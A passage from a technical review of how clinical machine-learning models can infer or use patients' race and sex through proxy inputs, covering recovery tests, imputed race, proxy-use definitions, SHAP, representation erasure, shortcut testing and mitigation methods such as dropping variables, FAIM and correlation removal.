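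The analyst can fix this by removing whole groups of related inputs. For the admission model, sensible groups are age and sex, the vital signs, the time and mode of arrival, the triage rating, and the complaint words. The analyst should also train a classifier on each group alone. If a group does well alone but removing it changes little, it overlaps with other inputs. A group works in combination with others if it does poorly alone but removing it lowers performance a lot, as in the example of ambulances and night arrivals.

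Testing smaller groups of inputs can then show why an input reveals race or sex, as comparing oximeter and arterial readings did for vital signs. An emergency department could similarly test the time of arrival separately from ambulance use. If the words in the patient's complaint matter, reading the ones with the most weight is probably quicker than calculating any statistic.

### Repeating the test

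A variable that is a proxy at one hospital may not be one at another. In the second emergency department covered by the study of laboratory testing, in Michigan, White patients were also nine years older than Black patients, so age would be a proxy for race in both places. But the share of women differed between the two groups by only 4 percentage points, compared with 10 in Boston, so the AUC for predicting race from sex was 0.52 instead of 0.55.

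Applying the Boston classifier unchanged at a second hospital shows whether the same clues work there, while training a new classifier on the second hospital's data shows whether race can be predicted from those data at all. Liao and Voldman's classifiers did much worse when applied unchanged at other hospitals, but that is little evidence of how well a classifier trained at one of those hospitals would do.

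A hospital with no partner can compare time periods instead. The Boston emergency records run from 2011 to 2019, long enough to run the test on the early years and again on the late ones. New oximeters or a new registration form could change the result, so the test is worth repeating after changes like these.

### Reporting the result by group

A single AUC for race can't show how well a model identifies patients in small groups, so the analyst should also report each group's AUPRC next to its share of patients, which is the AUPRC that guessing would get. In the Boston data, an AUPRC of 0.20 would be fairly strong for Asian patients, whose share is 0.045, but worse than guessing for white patients, who make up 0.585 of visits. *Dense phenotyping from electronic health records enables machine learning-based prediction* reports both measures for its predictions of premature birth in each racial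 group, along with the group's rate of premature birth.

Confidence intervals matter most for small groups. If a classifier separates 50 patients from a very large comparison group with an AUC of 0.75, the 95% interval is roughly 0.68 to 0.82. With 5,000 patients, it is about 0.74 to 0.76. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, a health system's audit of its own risk model, found that the AUC for emergency visits was highest among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, but warned that the group's small size might be the reason.

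The usual way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test patients and recalculates the AUC each time. He and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of patients rather than images, since several images of one person aren't independent. They calculated a conditional AUC only when they had enough people, such as at least 20 with and 20 without a chest tube for each diagnosis. They also shuffled the labels to see how high the AUC could get by chance, and in the X-ray data they counted a conditional AUC as a leak only if it was above 0.578. A hospital with few Asian or Native American patients might need a margin at least as wide.

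### When race is missing

All of this assumes that the hospital knows most patients' race. Leaving out patients whose race is missing can bias the results, because they differ from the rest. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, race was missing for 18% of white patients and 35% of Asian patients. White patients whose race was missing had a diabetes rate of 7.1%, compared with 12.4% for those recorded as white. In the BE-FAIR audit, patients of unknown race were also missing more of their other data.

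The alternative is to impute race, usually from names and addresses, but this can make a recovery test circular. If the hospital imputed race from addresses and the admission model uses a neighbourhood index, the classifier will partly recover the imputation formula. The same would happen with a model that uses diagnoses if race came from a tool like the one in Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky's *RIDDLE* (2018), which predicts race from disease history. Race imputed from names alone is safer for this test, though less accurate.

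Imputed race also distorts audits of whether a model or a hospital treats groups differently. An analyst can assign each patient the most likely race, or count a patient with a 70% chance of being Black as 0.7 of a Black patient. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) explains that the fractional method has an error that more data won't remove. If Black patients were less likely to be admitted than white patients with the same surname and address, the method would understate the gap in admissions. The paper's methods adjust the race probabilities using the outcome and some local records in which race is known. They gave better estimates on home-loan and voter data.

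Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied the other method, which assigns each person their most likely race. They used data on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records both names and self-reported race. Regression on the assigned labels estimates a mixture of the groups' effects, because each labelled group contains people from the others. Xin and colleagues give the method's accuracy for Black voters as 73.9%, but their counts show that this is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. Only 65% of Black voters got the right label, and 32% were labelled white.

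If the same error rates applied between Black and white patients, and the errors were otherwise unrelated to admission, the 14.8-point gap in the Boston admission rates would appear to be 9.8 points. The outcome-only baseline would fall from 0.574 to 0.549.

But the errors are usually related to the outcome, and the gap can grow instead. Xin and colleagues matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for someone of the same age and gender in the same zip code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If the errors had only mixed the groups, the gap would have shrunk to $1.71, but with imputed race it was $3.42. The errors followed neighbourhoods because the method tends to give people the race that predominates where they live, and premiums vary by neighbourhood too. After adjustment for age, gender and local income, poverty and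 unemployment, the gap was still larger with imputed race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

The insurance data probably exaggerate this effect, because a voter's premium depended only on address, age and gender. Admission depends mostly on how ill the patient is, but where people live affects how ill they are when they reach an emergency department, so a hospital can't assume that imputed race will err on the cautious side. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such audits as diagnostic and point to methods that report the range of gaps consistent with the imputed data instead of a single figure. Asking a few hundred of the patients with blank fields for their race would narrow that range and show how often the imputation is wrong for such patients.

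## Does a model use the race or sex information its inputs contain?

A model can receive information about race without using it. In the lung-function data described earlier, standing and sitting height together probably reveal much more about race than standing height alone. If a model receives both heights but learns to give sitting height no weight, its predictions use only standing height, while an attribute-recovery test on its inputs would use both.

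To find out whether a model uses race or sex information, an analyst usually has to change the model or its inputs and see what happens to the predictions. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this but have tested most of them on loan, policing or medical image data, not on hospital records.

### Proxy use as a formal property

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) looks for proxies among the steps of a model's calculation. It defines a model as using a proxy for race if the result of some step is closely associated with race and also influences the model's output.

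Their examples involve a bank that knows applicants' zip codes but not their race. Two of the zip codes are mostly white and two are mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the mostly white ones, the step that sorts zip codes is a proxy for race, and it determines the decision. If the bank lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black zip code, it could still infer applicants' race, but no step in its decision does so, so there is no proxy use. A bank could also favour the mostly white zip codes and balance its numbers by making offers to people elsewhere who have shown little interest in a loan. Approval rates by race might then look similar, although the decision would still include the step that sorts by race.

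Let P be the result of one step and Z the protected attribute. The association between them is

d(P, Z) = 1 − [H(P | Z) + H(Z | P)] / H(P, Z)

where H(P | Z) is the uncertainty about P, in bits, that remains for someone who knows Z, and H(P, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 0 if P and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The influence of P is the chance that the output changes when the analyst swaps one person's value of P for that of another person chosen at random, leaving everything else alone. A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some step has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

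The association has to run in both directions because enough inputs can predict almost any attribute, so a one-way rule would flag most models. This requirement makes the measure a poor fit for some hospital codes. In the earlier example, a fifth of the women and none of the men have the pregnancy code, yet its association with sex would be only 0.08 in a database with equal numbers of men and women.

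Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements, one being that replacing an input with a perfect predictor of it shouldn't change whether the model counts as using a proxy. Their definition therefore depends on how the model carries out its calculation, so an auditor needs to see inside the model. A hospital that buys its software may not be able to. Datta and colleagues leave it to a person to judge whether a given proxy use is wrong.

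### Searching a linear model for its strongest proxy

The method that Datta and colleagues describe checks the expressions in a model one at a time, so it can miss a proxy made up of many terms that each have little influence. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solve this problem for models of the form

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

They count as a component any sum P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ in which every α lies between 0 and 1. An α of 0 leaves a variable out, and an α of 0.5 includes half its contribution. The two measures become

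association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) Var(Z))

influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

The association is a squared correlation. The influence can exceed 1, because other parts of the model can cancel a component out.

The search fixes an association threshold and looks for the most influential component that meets it. Yeom and colleagues represent each variable as an arrow, and the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The components associated closely enough with race lie inside a cone around the arrow for race, and the longest of them is the most influential. Finding the longest arrow exactly can be hard, so they maximise an upper bound on its length instead, which standard software does in under a second. If the bound is too small to meet the influence threshold, the model has no proxy at those thresholds. Otherwise, it may or may not have one. In one of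 their tests, the bound put the influence at three to four times its true value.

A method for finding proxies was tested on a model that predicts violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 social and economic variables, none of which measures race directly. One component of the model, made up of 58 of the variables, had an influence of 0.34 and an association of 0.85 with the difference between the Black and white shares of the population, compared with 0.73 for the best single variable. Another component had an influence of 14.5, so the rest of the model cancelled most of its effect. Disregarding any one variable made little difference, because the others yielded proxies nearly as strong.

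These results are for towns, and a hospital should expect associations far below 0.85 for patients. By the bell-curve arithmetic used earlier, an AUC of 0.83 for separating Black from white patients corresponds to an association of 0.31 if the groups are the same size, and 0.15 if 11% of the patients are Black, as in the Boston intensive care data. With equal groups, an association of 0.85 would require an AUC above 0.999. A hospital would therefore need a low threshold, and Yeom and colleagues advise against setting it much above 0.05.

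They also tried the method on data about individuals, from the Chicago police's score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. No component whose association with race exceeded about 0.04 had an influence above 0.05. Much of what they found came from gang membership, which they treated as a variable the police might be justified in using. Once they exempted it, no remaining component had an association above 0.033. A hospital could exempt a variable such as kidney function in the same way.

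### Training the same model with and without race

A more common test is to train a model twice, once with the race field and once without, and compare the predictions. Licoppe and colleagues did this with the 376,211 emergency visits described earlier. Adding race raised the AUC for admission only from 0.838 to 0.839, but predictions for particular groups can change even when the AUC barely does.

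Both models were small neural networks. Two networks with the same inputs can make different predictions if they start from different random weights, so Licoppe and colleagues gave both the same starting weights, except those for race, and trained them on the same batches of visits. They repeated the procedure 50 times and averaged the predictions. For each visit in a held-out 30% of the data, they then subtracted the race-blind prediction from the one made with race.

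The experiment had three versions. The first used the data as they were. The second duplicated randomly chosen visits by non-white patients until every group was as large as the white group. The third used these balanced data but shuffled the race labels before making predictions, then reported the results by patients' original recorded race. The table gives the average shift in the predicted chance of admission, in percentage points, with the effect size in brackets.

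| Recorded group | Original data | Balanced groups | Balanced, race labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +1.9 (1.00) | +3.2 (1.22) | +0.2 (0.13) |
| Black | −3.1 (−1.23) | −1.5 (−0.65) | +0.3 (0.22) |
| Hispanic | −5.0 (−1.35) | −3.0 (−1.00) | 0.0 (−0.03) |
| Asian | −1.2 (−0.67) | +0.5 (0.23) | −0.3 (−0.18) |
| Other | −1.0 (−0.63) | +0.2 (0.14) | +0.8 (0.52) |

The abstract mixes figures from different columns. Its shifts of 3.2, −1.5 and −3.0 points for white, Black and Hispanic patients come from the balanced data, but the effect sizes next to them (1.00, −1.23 and −1.35) come from the original data. It also mislabels the balanced-data effect sizes for white and Hispanic patients, 1.22 and −1.00, as percentages.

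Shuffling the labels nearly removed the shifts for white, Black and Hispanic patients, so those shifts came from the race field and not from some accident of training. (Licoppe and colleagues call all the shuffled effects negligible, but 0.52 for the "other" group is medium-sized on their own scale.)

A large effect size here probably means that the shifts in predictions were consistent, not that they were big. Cohen's d divides a difference by a standard deviation, and Licoppe and colleagues call anything above 0.8 large. A d of 1.00 for a shift of 1.9 points implies a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Predicted chances of admission must vary between patients by many times that in a model with an AUC of 0.84, so the divisor is probably the variation in the shifts themselves.

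Small shifts still matter for patients near the cut-off. Adding race lowered the share of admitted patients whom the model flagged from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients, while the share for white patients rose slightly, from 64.7% to 65.4%. Licoppe and colleagues warn that a model with race could miss patients who need admission. The model with race also raised fewer false alarms among Black patients, correctly leaving unflagged 92.9% of those sent home, up from 88.6%. Which change matters more depends on whether doctors were right to admit fewer Black patients, which the data can't show.

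The comparison shows that a model uses race when it has the field, but not how much the race-blind model relies on proxies, because each shift measures only what the race field adds to the other inputs. If the model with race matches each group's admission rate on average, as its calibration curves roughly suggest, the race-blind model must have predicted admission for about 41.5% of white patients' visits and 31.7% of Black patients' visits. It would then have reproduced about 10 points of the 14.8-point gap between the groups' admission rates without receiving race.

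Some of those 10 points probably come from age, since the white patients were older on average. Some could come from complaint words or modes of arrival that act as proxies for race. To separate the two, an analyst could compare the race-blind predictions for Black and white patients of the same age with the same triage rating and similar vital signs. Any remaining gap would have to come from the other inputs.

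### Ranking the inputs with SHAP

Analysts often use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to see which inputs a model relies on. SHAP divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs. An input's contribution is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. Analysts then rank the inputs by importance, measured as the average size of each input's contributions across all patients.

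In both of Licoppe and colleagues' models, the patient's main complaint ranked far above every other input, followed by age, triage rating and mode of arrival. Race ranked low where it was included, even though it lowered Hispanic patients' predictions by 5 points on average. Hispanic patients made up 8% of the total, and a ranking over all patients can easily hide an effect concentrated in a group that small.

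SHAP is even less informative about a race-blind model, because it can only assign credit to inputs the model has. It might give age and the complaint most of the credit without showing how much of either's usefulness comes from its association with race. Licoppe and colleagues combined the contributions of about a thousand complaint words into one total, which would hide any single word that revealed a patient's background. When two inputs carry the same information, SHAP can split the credit between them, making each look less important. A SHAP ranking is most useful alongside the recovery test, to see whether the model relies on the inputs that reveal race.

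### Erasing race from a hidden layer

Liao and Voldman used *probing*, which tests whether an attribute can be predicted from a model's hidden layers, and found race in networks that had never received it as an input. To test whether a model uses the attribute, an analyst can erase it from a layer, retrain the last step of the model on what remains, and measure how much worse the predictions get. Most research of this kind uses chest X-rays, which contain a good deal of information about a patient's sex and race.

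In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 230,697 X-rays from the same Boston hospital to test six existing image networks. They trained simple classifiers on the networks' outputs to detect ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs, and erased 24 patient attributes one at a time. Sex was recoverable with an AUC of 0.942, but erasing it lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001. Black or white race was recoverable with an AUC of 0.83, and erasing it lowered the AUC for the findings by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover, with an AUC of 0.774, but erasing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The size of the drop depended mainly on how strongly an attribute was associated with the findings, and much less on how easily it could be recovered.

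The erasure removed only the information a linear classifier can use. A more flexible classifier could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. The result therefore applies to a simple last step on top of a fixed network, and a hospital that retrained the whole network might get a different result.

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Ritvij Sharma (2026) found that erasing age and sex together made disease detection worse in all 12 combinations of model and disease tested, on X-rays and photographs of the retina. The largest loss was 0.09, for glaucoma. The losses on chest X-rays were between 0.013 and 0.026, and Kim and colleagues found a loss of 0.012 from erasing age alone, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

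Sharma's study helps explain such losses. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc. Erasing age could therefore lower performance because the model was flagging old-looking eyes, which more often have glaucoma, or because the erasure also removed real signs of the disease. Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex, so that age and sex no longer predicted the diagnosis. Within these pairs, erasing age and sex lowered performance by no more than 0.005, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect. The models had therefore been using age and sex as statistical evidence of disease, which Sharma calls a shortcut. This isn't always a mistake, since age is a risk factor, but it makes a model more likely to flag a healthy patient whose eyes look old. Sharma didn't test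 race.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) finds race, sex and age encoded in the last layers of models for X-ray, eye and skin images, and argues that encoding them leads to performance gaps between groups. In Kim and colleagues' data, however, the gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups averaged 0.069, and erasing race left it almost unchanged.

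*Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, November 2026) reports mixed results from X-rays of 15,000 patients in CheXpert, a public dataset. The study measured how often a model called a sick patient healthy. Sex was recoverable with an AUC of up to 1.00, but the gap between men and women was close to zero, so strong encoding need not produce a gap. Models missed illness more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group, and erasing age, sex and race together cut that gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one network and from 13.6 to 10.1 with another. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with the first network, but this change was too uncertain to rely on, and the gap hardly changed with the second.

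(Askari and Golnari's main finding concerns privacy. How strongly a network encoded a patient's demographics had almost no bearing on whether an attacker could tell that the patient was in the training data.)

Part of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues may come from using different measures. The AUC depends on how patients are ranked within each group, while the rate of missed illness depends on where a shared cut-off falls among each group's scores. Erasing age can shift one group's scores relative to another's without changing the order within either.

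### Shortcut testing

Erasing an attribute gives two versions of a model to compare. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) compares a series of versions that contain different amounts of information about the attribute, and checks whether the models' fairness changes with that amount.

Brown and colleagues added a second output to a disease-prediction network to predict the patient's age or race. During training, corrections from this output also change the shared part of the network. Multiplying the corrections by a positive number makes the shared part encode the attribute more strongly, and multiplying them by a negative number makes it encode the attribute less strongly. For each test, they trained 125 networks, using five random starts for each of 25 multipliers. They then measured how well each network's shared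 part predicted the attribute and how much the network's error rates differed between groups. A correlation between these two measurements indicates that the model uses the attribute as a shortcut.

In chest X-rays of patients recorded as Black or white, networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair at detecting an enlarged heart (correlation 0.47). Some were fairer than the original network and just as accurate. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions, and a network for detecting acne encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on this gap (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07), so the cause probably lay elsewhere, perhaps in how acne looks on older skin.

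The method detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm it does. It also needs enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably, and a multiplier that changes the encoding. No published study seems to have applied it to electronic health records. Licoppe and colleagues' admission model would be a good candidate because it is a small network, already trained 50 times in each version. Models built from decision trees don't learn through corrections of this kind, so an analyst would have to vary the encoding another way, such as by resampling the training data.

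In the closest work on health records, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) audit the data before anyone trains a model. They score each attribute on how strongly it is associated with the outcome and how well the other data predict it. A model could exploit an attribute that scores high on both. In records of 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most predictable attributes recorded that a value was missing, such as a temperature reading. They estimate that relying on some of the attributes could lower a model's AUC by up to 0.2 if the association with death didn't hold elsewhere.

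Drenkow and colleagues also audited 5,201 passages from clinical notes, for a task of spotting stigmatising descriptions of patients. In two of three versions of the task, the medical specialty that a note came from was more strongly associated with the label than the patient's race or sex. They infer that models are more likely to pick up specialty than race or sex. But in those data every obstetrics patient was female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that used specialty would be using a strong proxy for both.

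### Separating illness from biased care

None of these tests shows why an attribute is related to the outcome. Black patients might be diagnosed with a disease more often because they have it more often, or because doctors judge the same symptoms differently. Many models use diagnoses as inputs or labels, and Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis try to separate these two explanations for them in *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference*.

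Let D be the patient's attribute, Y the diagnosis, and M the patient's true state of health. One path runs from D through M to Y, and the other runs directly from D to Y. They want to measure the direct path,

θ = average of [Y(D = 1, M = m) − Y(D = 0, M = m)]

the difference in diagnosis between two people who have the same health and differ only in the attribute.

Researchers can observe only imperfect signs of underlying health, M. Adjusting for blood tests and blood pressure removes part of the difference in health between two groups, and an ordinary regression would count the rest as bias. The method therefore uses one set of signs that a doctor might see, such as laboratory results, and another that a doctor wouldn't, such as survey answers about pain and sleep. Because both sets reflect the same underlying health, comparing them helps to correct for what the laboratory results miss.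 In a simulation with a true θ of 0.5, this method gave 0.54, and an ordinary regression on the observed variables gave 1.10.

The correction relies on the strong assumptions that the attribute affects the laboratory results only through health and that the survey answers are related to the diagnosis only through health. It also requires that both sets of variables capture all the relevant dimensions of health, that the analyst has measured other causes such as income, and that the main relationships are linear. Menstruation lowers haemoglobin in healthy women, so a blood count would violate the first assumption for sex unless M included menstruation.

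Some of these assumptions can be partly tested. Using UK Biobank data, Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis found that their full sets of signs failed the tests. They then used a procedure that searches for subsets that pass, and obtained estimates that were valid by their criteria for 34 of 102 attribute-diagnosis pairs. Passing after such a search is weaker evidence, especially since they chose the subsets and made the estimates on the same data.

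Some of the estimates are hard to accept. For women and heart disease θ was −0.19, and for Black participants and chronic kidney disease it was +0.14. If these are differences in probability, each is larger in magnitude than the share of all participants with that diagnosis (10.7% for heart disease and 5.0% for chronic kidney disease). It is also unexpected that the kidney estimate is positive, because doctors at the time often used an equation that under-detected kidney disease in Black patients. Removing a few influential participants reduced the estimates considerably.

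Even a reliable estimate of θ would describe doctors' decisions, not a model trained on them. In a race-blind admission model, race can affect the score only through the inputs. Some inputs, such as heart rate, mostly reflect illness, while others, such as the triage rating, partly reflect staff judgement. To find out how much of the model's racial gap comes from biased care, an analyst has to decide which inputs to treat as reflecting illness and which as reflecting staff judgement, and can't do so from the data alone.

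## Should a variable that acts as a proxy be removed?

A hospital that knows its model uses a proxy can drop the variable, transform it so that it no longer tracks race or sex, adjust the model or its cut-offs, look for a more direct measure, or keep the variable and monitor the results for each group. Researchers have tried most of these approaches on clinical data, though more often on race and sex themselves than on a particular proxy.

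### Dropping the variable

Yuan, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*, tried the simplest option on 46,630 records from an earlier release of the Boston intensive care database. They predicted how long patients would stay, removed sex from the 212 inputs, and then also removed the most important inputs that correlated with sex. With everything included, their best model had an AUC of 0.714 for men and 0.699 for women. The gap of 0.015 was the same after both removals. When they did this for age, the differences between age groups grew slightly. Removing the race field changed the overall AUC by 0.0003. (The paper labels the race results as coming from a diabetes dataset, but everyone in that dataset was a Pima woman, so they almost certainly come from the hospital records.)

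In a small set of 3,772 thyroid records, removing the proxies for age made the model's performance less even across age groups. Its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.990 for patients up to 40 and hardly changed for older ones. Yuan and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary, and the differences in the hospital data weren't statistically significant.

Dropping a few proxies may achieve little because other inputs carry the same information, as Yeom and colleagues found in their crime model. The choice of measure also matters, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still miss far more sick patients in one of them. Yuan and colleagues compared the model's accuracy within each group.

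Heart-risk scores show the same limitation. Healio's *Removal of race from MESA score does not affect heart disease risk* (2024) reports that a score based on coronary calcium and standard risk factors predicted heart disease about as well without race as with it. Healio's *Removing race from heart disease risk calculator does not impact ASCVD prediction* (2023) reports a similar result for the Pooled Cohort Equations, where adding social determinants didn't improve prediction either. The second result concerns only how well the equations rank patients by risk, so it doesn't show whether the predicted risks match observed rates (calibration).

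### Adjusting the model or its cut-offs

Many models predict almost equally well while weighting their inputs differently. In *FAIM*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) generated hundreds of logistic regression models that predicted admission from emergency visits in Boston and Singapore nearly as well as the best one. They ranked these models by how equal their error rates were across groups defined by race and sex, so that clinicians and developers could choose among the top ones. In Boston the top-ranked model used neither race nor sex, and in Singapore it left out race but kept sex.

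The table compares FAIM with some alternatives. The gap is the percentage-point difference in sensitivity (the share of admitted patients whom the model flags) between the best- and worst-served groups. The accuracy columns give the average of sensitivity and specificity, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Method | Gap, Boston | Accuracy, Boston | Gap, Singapore | Accuracy, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
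| Ordinary model with race and sex | 31.6 | 0.72 | 29.9 | 0.73 |
| Race and sex dropped | 15.9 | 0.72 | 25.2 | 0.73 |
| FAIM | 13.4 | 0.72 | 23.4 | 0.73 |
| Reweighing training patients | 20.6 | 0.72 | 24.4 | 0.73 |
| "Reductions" (a fairness rule during training) | 3.7 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 0.66 |
| Altering predictions afterwards | 73.4 | 0.59 | 68.5 | 0.60 |

Dropping race and sex accounted for 86% of FAIM's improvement in Boston and 72% in Singapore. Changing the weights on the other inputs added a little more. In Boston, the main change was to give less weight to the patient's pain score.

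Liu, Ning and colleagues say that the reductions method heavily degraded performance, because its AUC in Boston was 0.706 against 0.790 for the ordinary model. But that method returns only a yes or a no, and the AUC of a yes-or-no answer is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Judged the same way, the ordinary model scores 0.72. In Boston, then, the method nearly closed the gap at a cost of about 0.01, which makes it look better than FAIM. In Singapore the cost was real. (The last row is odd, because that method is supposed to equalise error rates, and something may have gone wrong in this use of it.)

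All the gaps were calculated by treating past admissions as the correct answer, so a model with no gap could still miss patients whom doctors wrongly sent home.

### Removing the correlation

A developer can also transform an input until it no longer correlates with race or sex. The *correlation remover* does this by regressing each input x on the attribute s and subtracting what the regression explains:

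x′ = x − w(s − s̄)

Here w is the slope of the regression and s̄ is the average of s. For a yes-or-no attribute, the result is each patient's difference from the average of their own group, plus a constant.

A woman of 168 cm and a man of 182 cm are each 7 cm above the average height for their sex, so the method gives them the same transformed height. But a ventilator set at 6 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight should give her about 360 mL of air per breath and him about 460 mL.

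The method can leave race identifiable from yes-or-no inputs. Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024), in *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, applied it to a model that included insurance. About 9% of the Black patients had Medicaid, compared with 3% of the white patients. After the transformation, a Medicaid patient has a value of about 0.91 if Black and 0.97 if white, and a patient without Medicaid has −0.09 if Black and −0.03 if white. The new column is uncorrelated with race, but each value occurs in only one group. A model built from decision trees can separate these values, so it could identify a patient's race exactly. Carbunaru and colleagues used such a model but didn't report whether this happened. The method also needs each patient's race and sex to transform the inputs, so the finished model isn't race-blind in use.

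They used the records of 16,481 Americans who had their bladders removed because of cancer to predict who would die within five years. They compared the correlation remover with two other methods. *Exponentiated gradient* retrains the model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to patients from groups for which it did badly the time before. A *threshold optimiser* leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate cut-off for each group. They measured fairness with the equalised odds ratio, which compares error rates across groups and is 1 when they are equal.

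| Model | Equalised odds ratio | F₁ score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.619 | 0.860 |
| Correlation remover | 0.750 | 0.861 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.667 | 0.861 |
| Threshold optimiser | 0.750 | 0.847 |

The F₁ score combines precision and recall. Since 75% of the patients died, a rule that predicted death for everyone would score 0.854 and have equal error rates. The original model came close to that rule, because it predicted death for 83% of the patients who survived. The threshold optimiser had a lower F₁ than that rule.

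The improvement in fairness also depends on very few patients. The test data had 39 Asian patients, about 10 of them women, and only about three of those women survived. One patient can move a ratio based on the worst-served group from 0.667 to 0.750.

### Isolating race inside a network

Liao and Voldman found information about race in the hidden layers of neural networks that did not have race as an input. They designed STEER to confine such information to a part of the network that a developer can remove.

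STEER compresses a patient's hourly measurements into a smaller set of numbers, called a *latent space*, from which another network tries to rebuild the original measurements. The latent space has a sensitive part, b, and a non-sensitive part, z. Training maximises

(β/T) × reconstruction quality + α × (how well b predicts race) − γ × (overlap between b and z) − θ × (error in the clinical forecast)

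where T is the length of the patient's record and the Greek letters set the importance of each goal. (The first term also includes a penalty that keeps the latent numbers close to a standard bell curve.) The clinical forecast, in this case of the next day's SOFA score, uses only z.

When Liao and Voldman isolated race, the average forecast error rose from 1.69 to 1.76 points, or 4%. Isolating sex or age raised the error by 2% to 4%. Isolating all three at once raised it by at least 12%, and it reached 2.91 points when they gave the most weight to predicting the attributes.

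They judged the separation by how well b predicts race, with an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.833 for the raw data. A hospital would want to know how well z predicts race, since the forecast uses z, but they don't report this. The penalty on overlap should reduce the information about race in z, but we can't tell by how much without a recovery test on z.

### What erasure has to give up

Linear erasure is simpler because it works on a network that is already trained. If E is the list of numbers that the network computes for a patient, the method known as LEACE replaces it with

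E − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (E − μ)

where μ is the average of E and Σ describes how its numbers vary together. The formula rescales the numbers, finds the direction along which the two groups' averages differ, deletes that direction (P picks it out) and reverses the scaling. Every weighted sum of the new numbers then has the same average in both groups, at least in the data used for fitting.

He and colleagues prove that this kind of erasure has a price whenever the outcome and the attribute are associated. The argument is short, and the Boston emergency data, with admission rates of 43.4% for white patients' visits and 28.6% for Black patients' visits, can illustrate it. Suppose that a linear score is on average d points higher for admitted patients than for patients sent home, in both groups. If patients sent home average m points, a group's overall average is m plus d times its admission rate. Erasure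 makes the overall averages equal:

m(white) + 0.434d = m(Black) + 0.286d

so m(Black) − m(white) = 0.148d. Black patients now score higher on average than white patients with the same outcome. The score still reveals something about race to anyone who knows the outcome, and the only way to avoid this is for d to be 0, in which case the score says nothing about admission on average. He and colleagues prove a similar result for scores of any kind when erasure removes all information about the attribute. Erasure must therefore either destroy the useful signal or leave information behind.

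Whether the 0.148d is a fault depends on why the admission rates differ. If white patients were sicker, erasure makes the model underestimate their need relative to Black patients'. If doctors sent too many Black patients home, erasure pushes the scores in the right direction, but would push them by the right amount only by chance.

Removing a variable lowers a model's accuracy more when the variable is more closely associated with the outcome. In the chest X-rays described earlier, chest tubes and collapsed lungs occurred together so often that erasing the tubes lowered a linear model's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A more flexible model's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Race and admission are much less closely linked. By He and colleagues' formula, which assumes bell-curve scores, a linear admission model with an AUC of 0.84 would lose less than 0.01 overall. The chance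 that it ranks an admitted white patient above a Black patient who was sent home would fall from 84% to 80%.

He and colleagues also tested an eraser that removes the difference between groups separately among patients with and without the diagnosis. It kept the linear model's AUC at 0.865 but hid the tubes about as poorly as LEACE did. A hospital that used this version for race would accept the existing association between race and admission as legitimate.

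### Finding a more direct measure

The most appealing option is to replace race or its proxy with what it stands for. Shah and colleagues did this with sitting height in the lung equations, and GEMA-Na does it for kidney function more fully than MELD 3.0 does. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) makes the case for cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function that depends less on muscle than creatinine does.

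UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections, shows how hard it is to tell whether replacing a variable has helped. Doctors use it for feverish children under two, who can't give a urine sample on request. If the estimated risk of infection is at least 2%, the calculator recommends inserting a catheter to collect urine. The 2018 version used race (Black or not), which the 2022 version replaced with a history of infection and fever lasting at least 48 hours. Sensitivity stayed around 95% and specificity around 35%.

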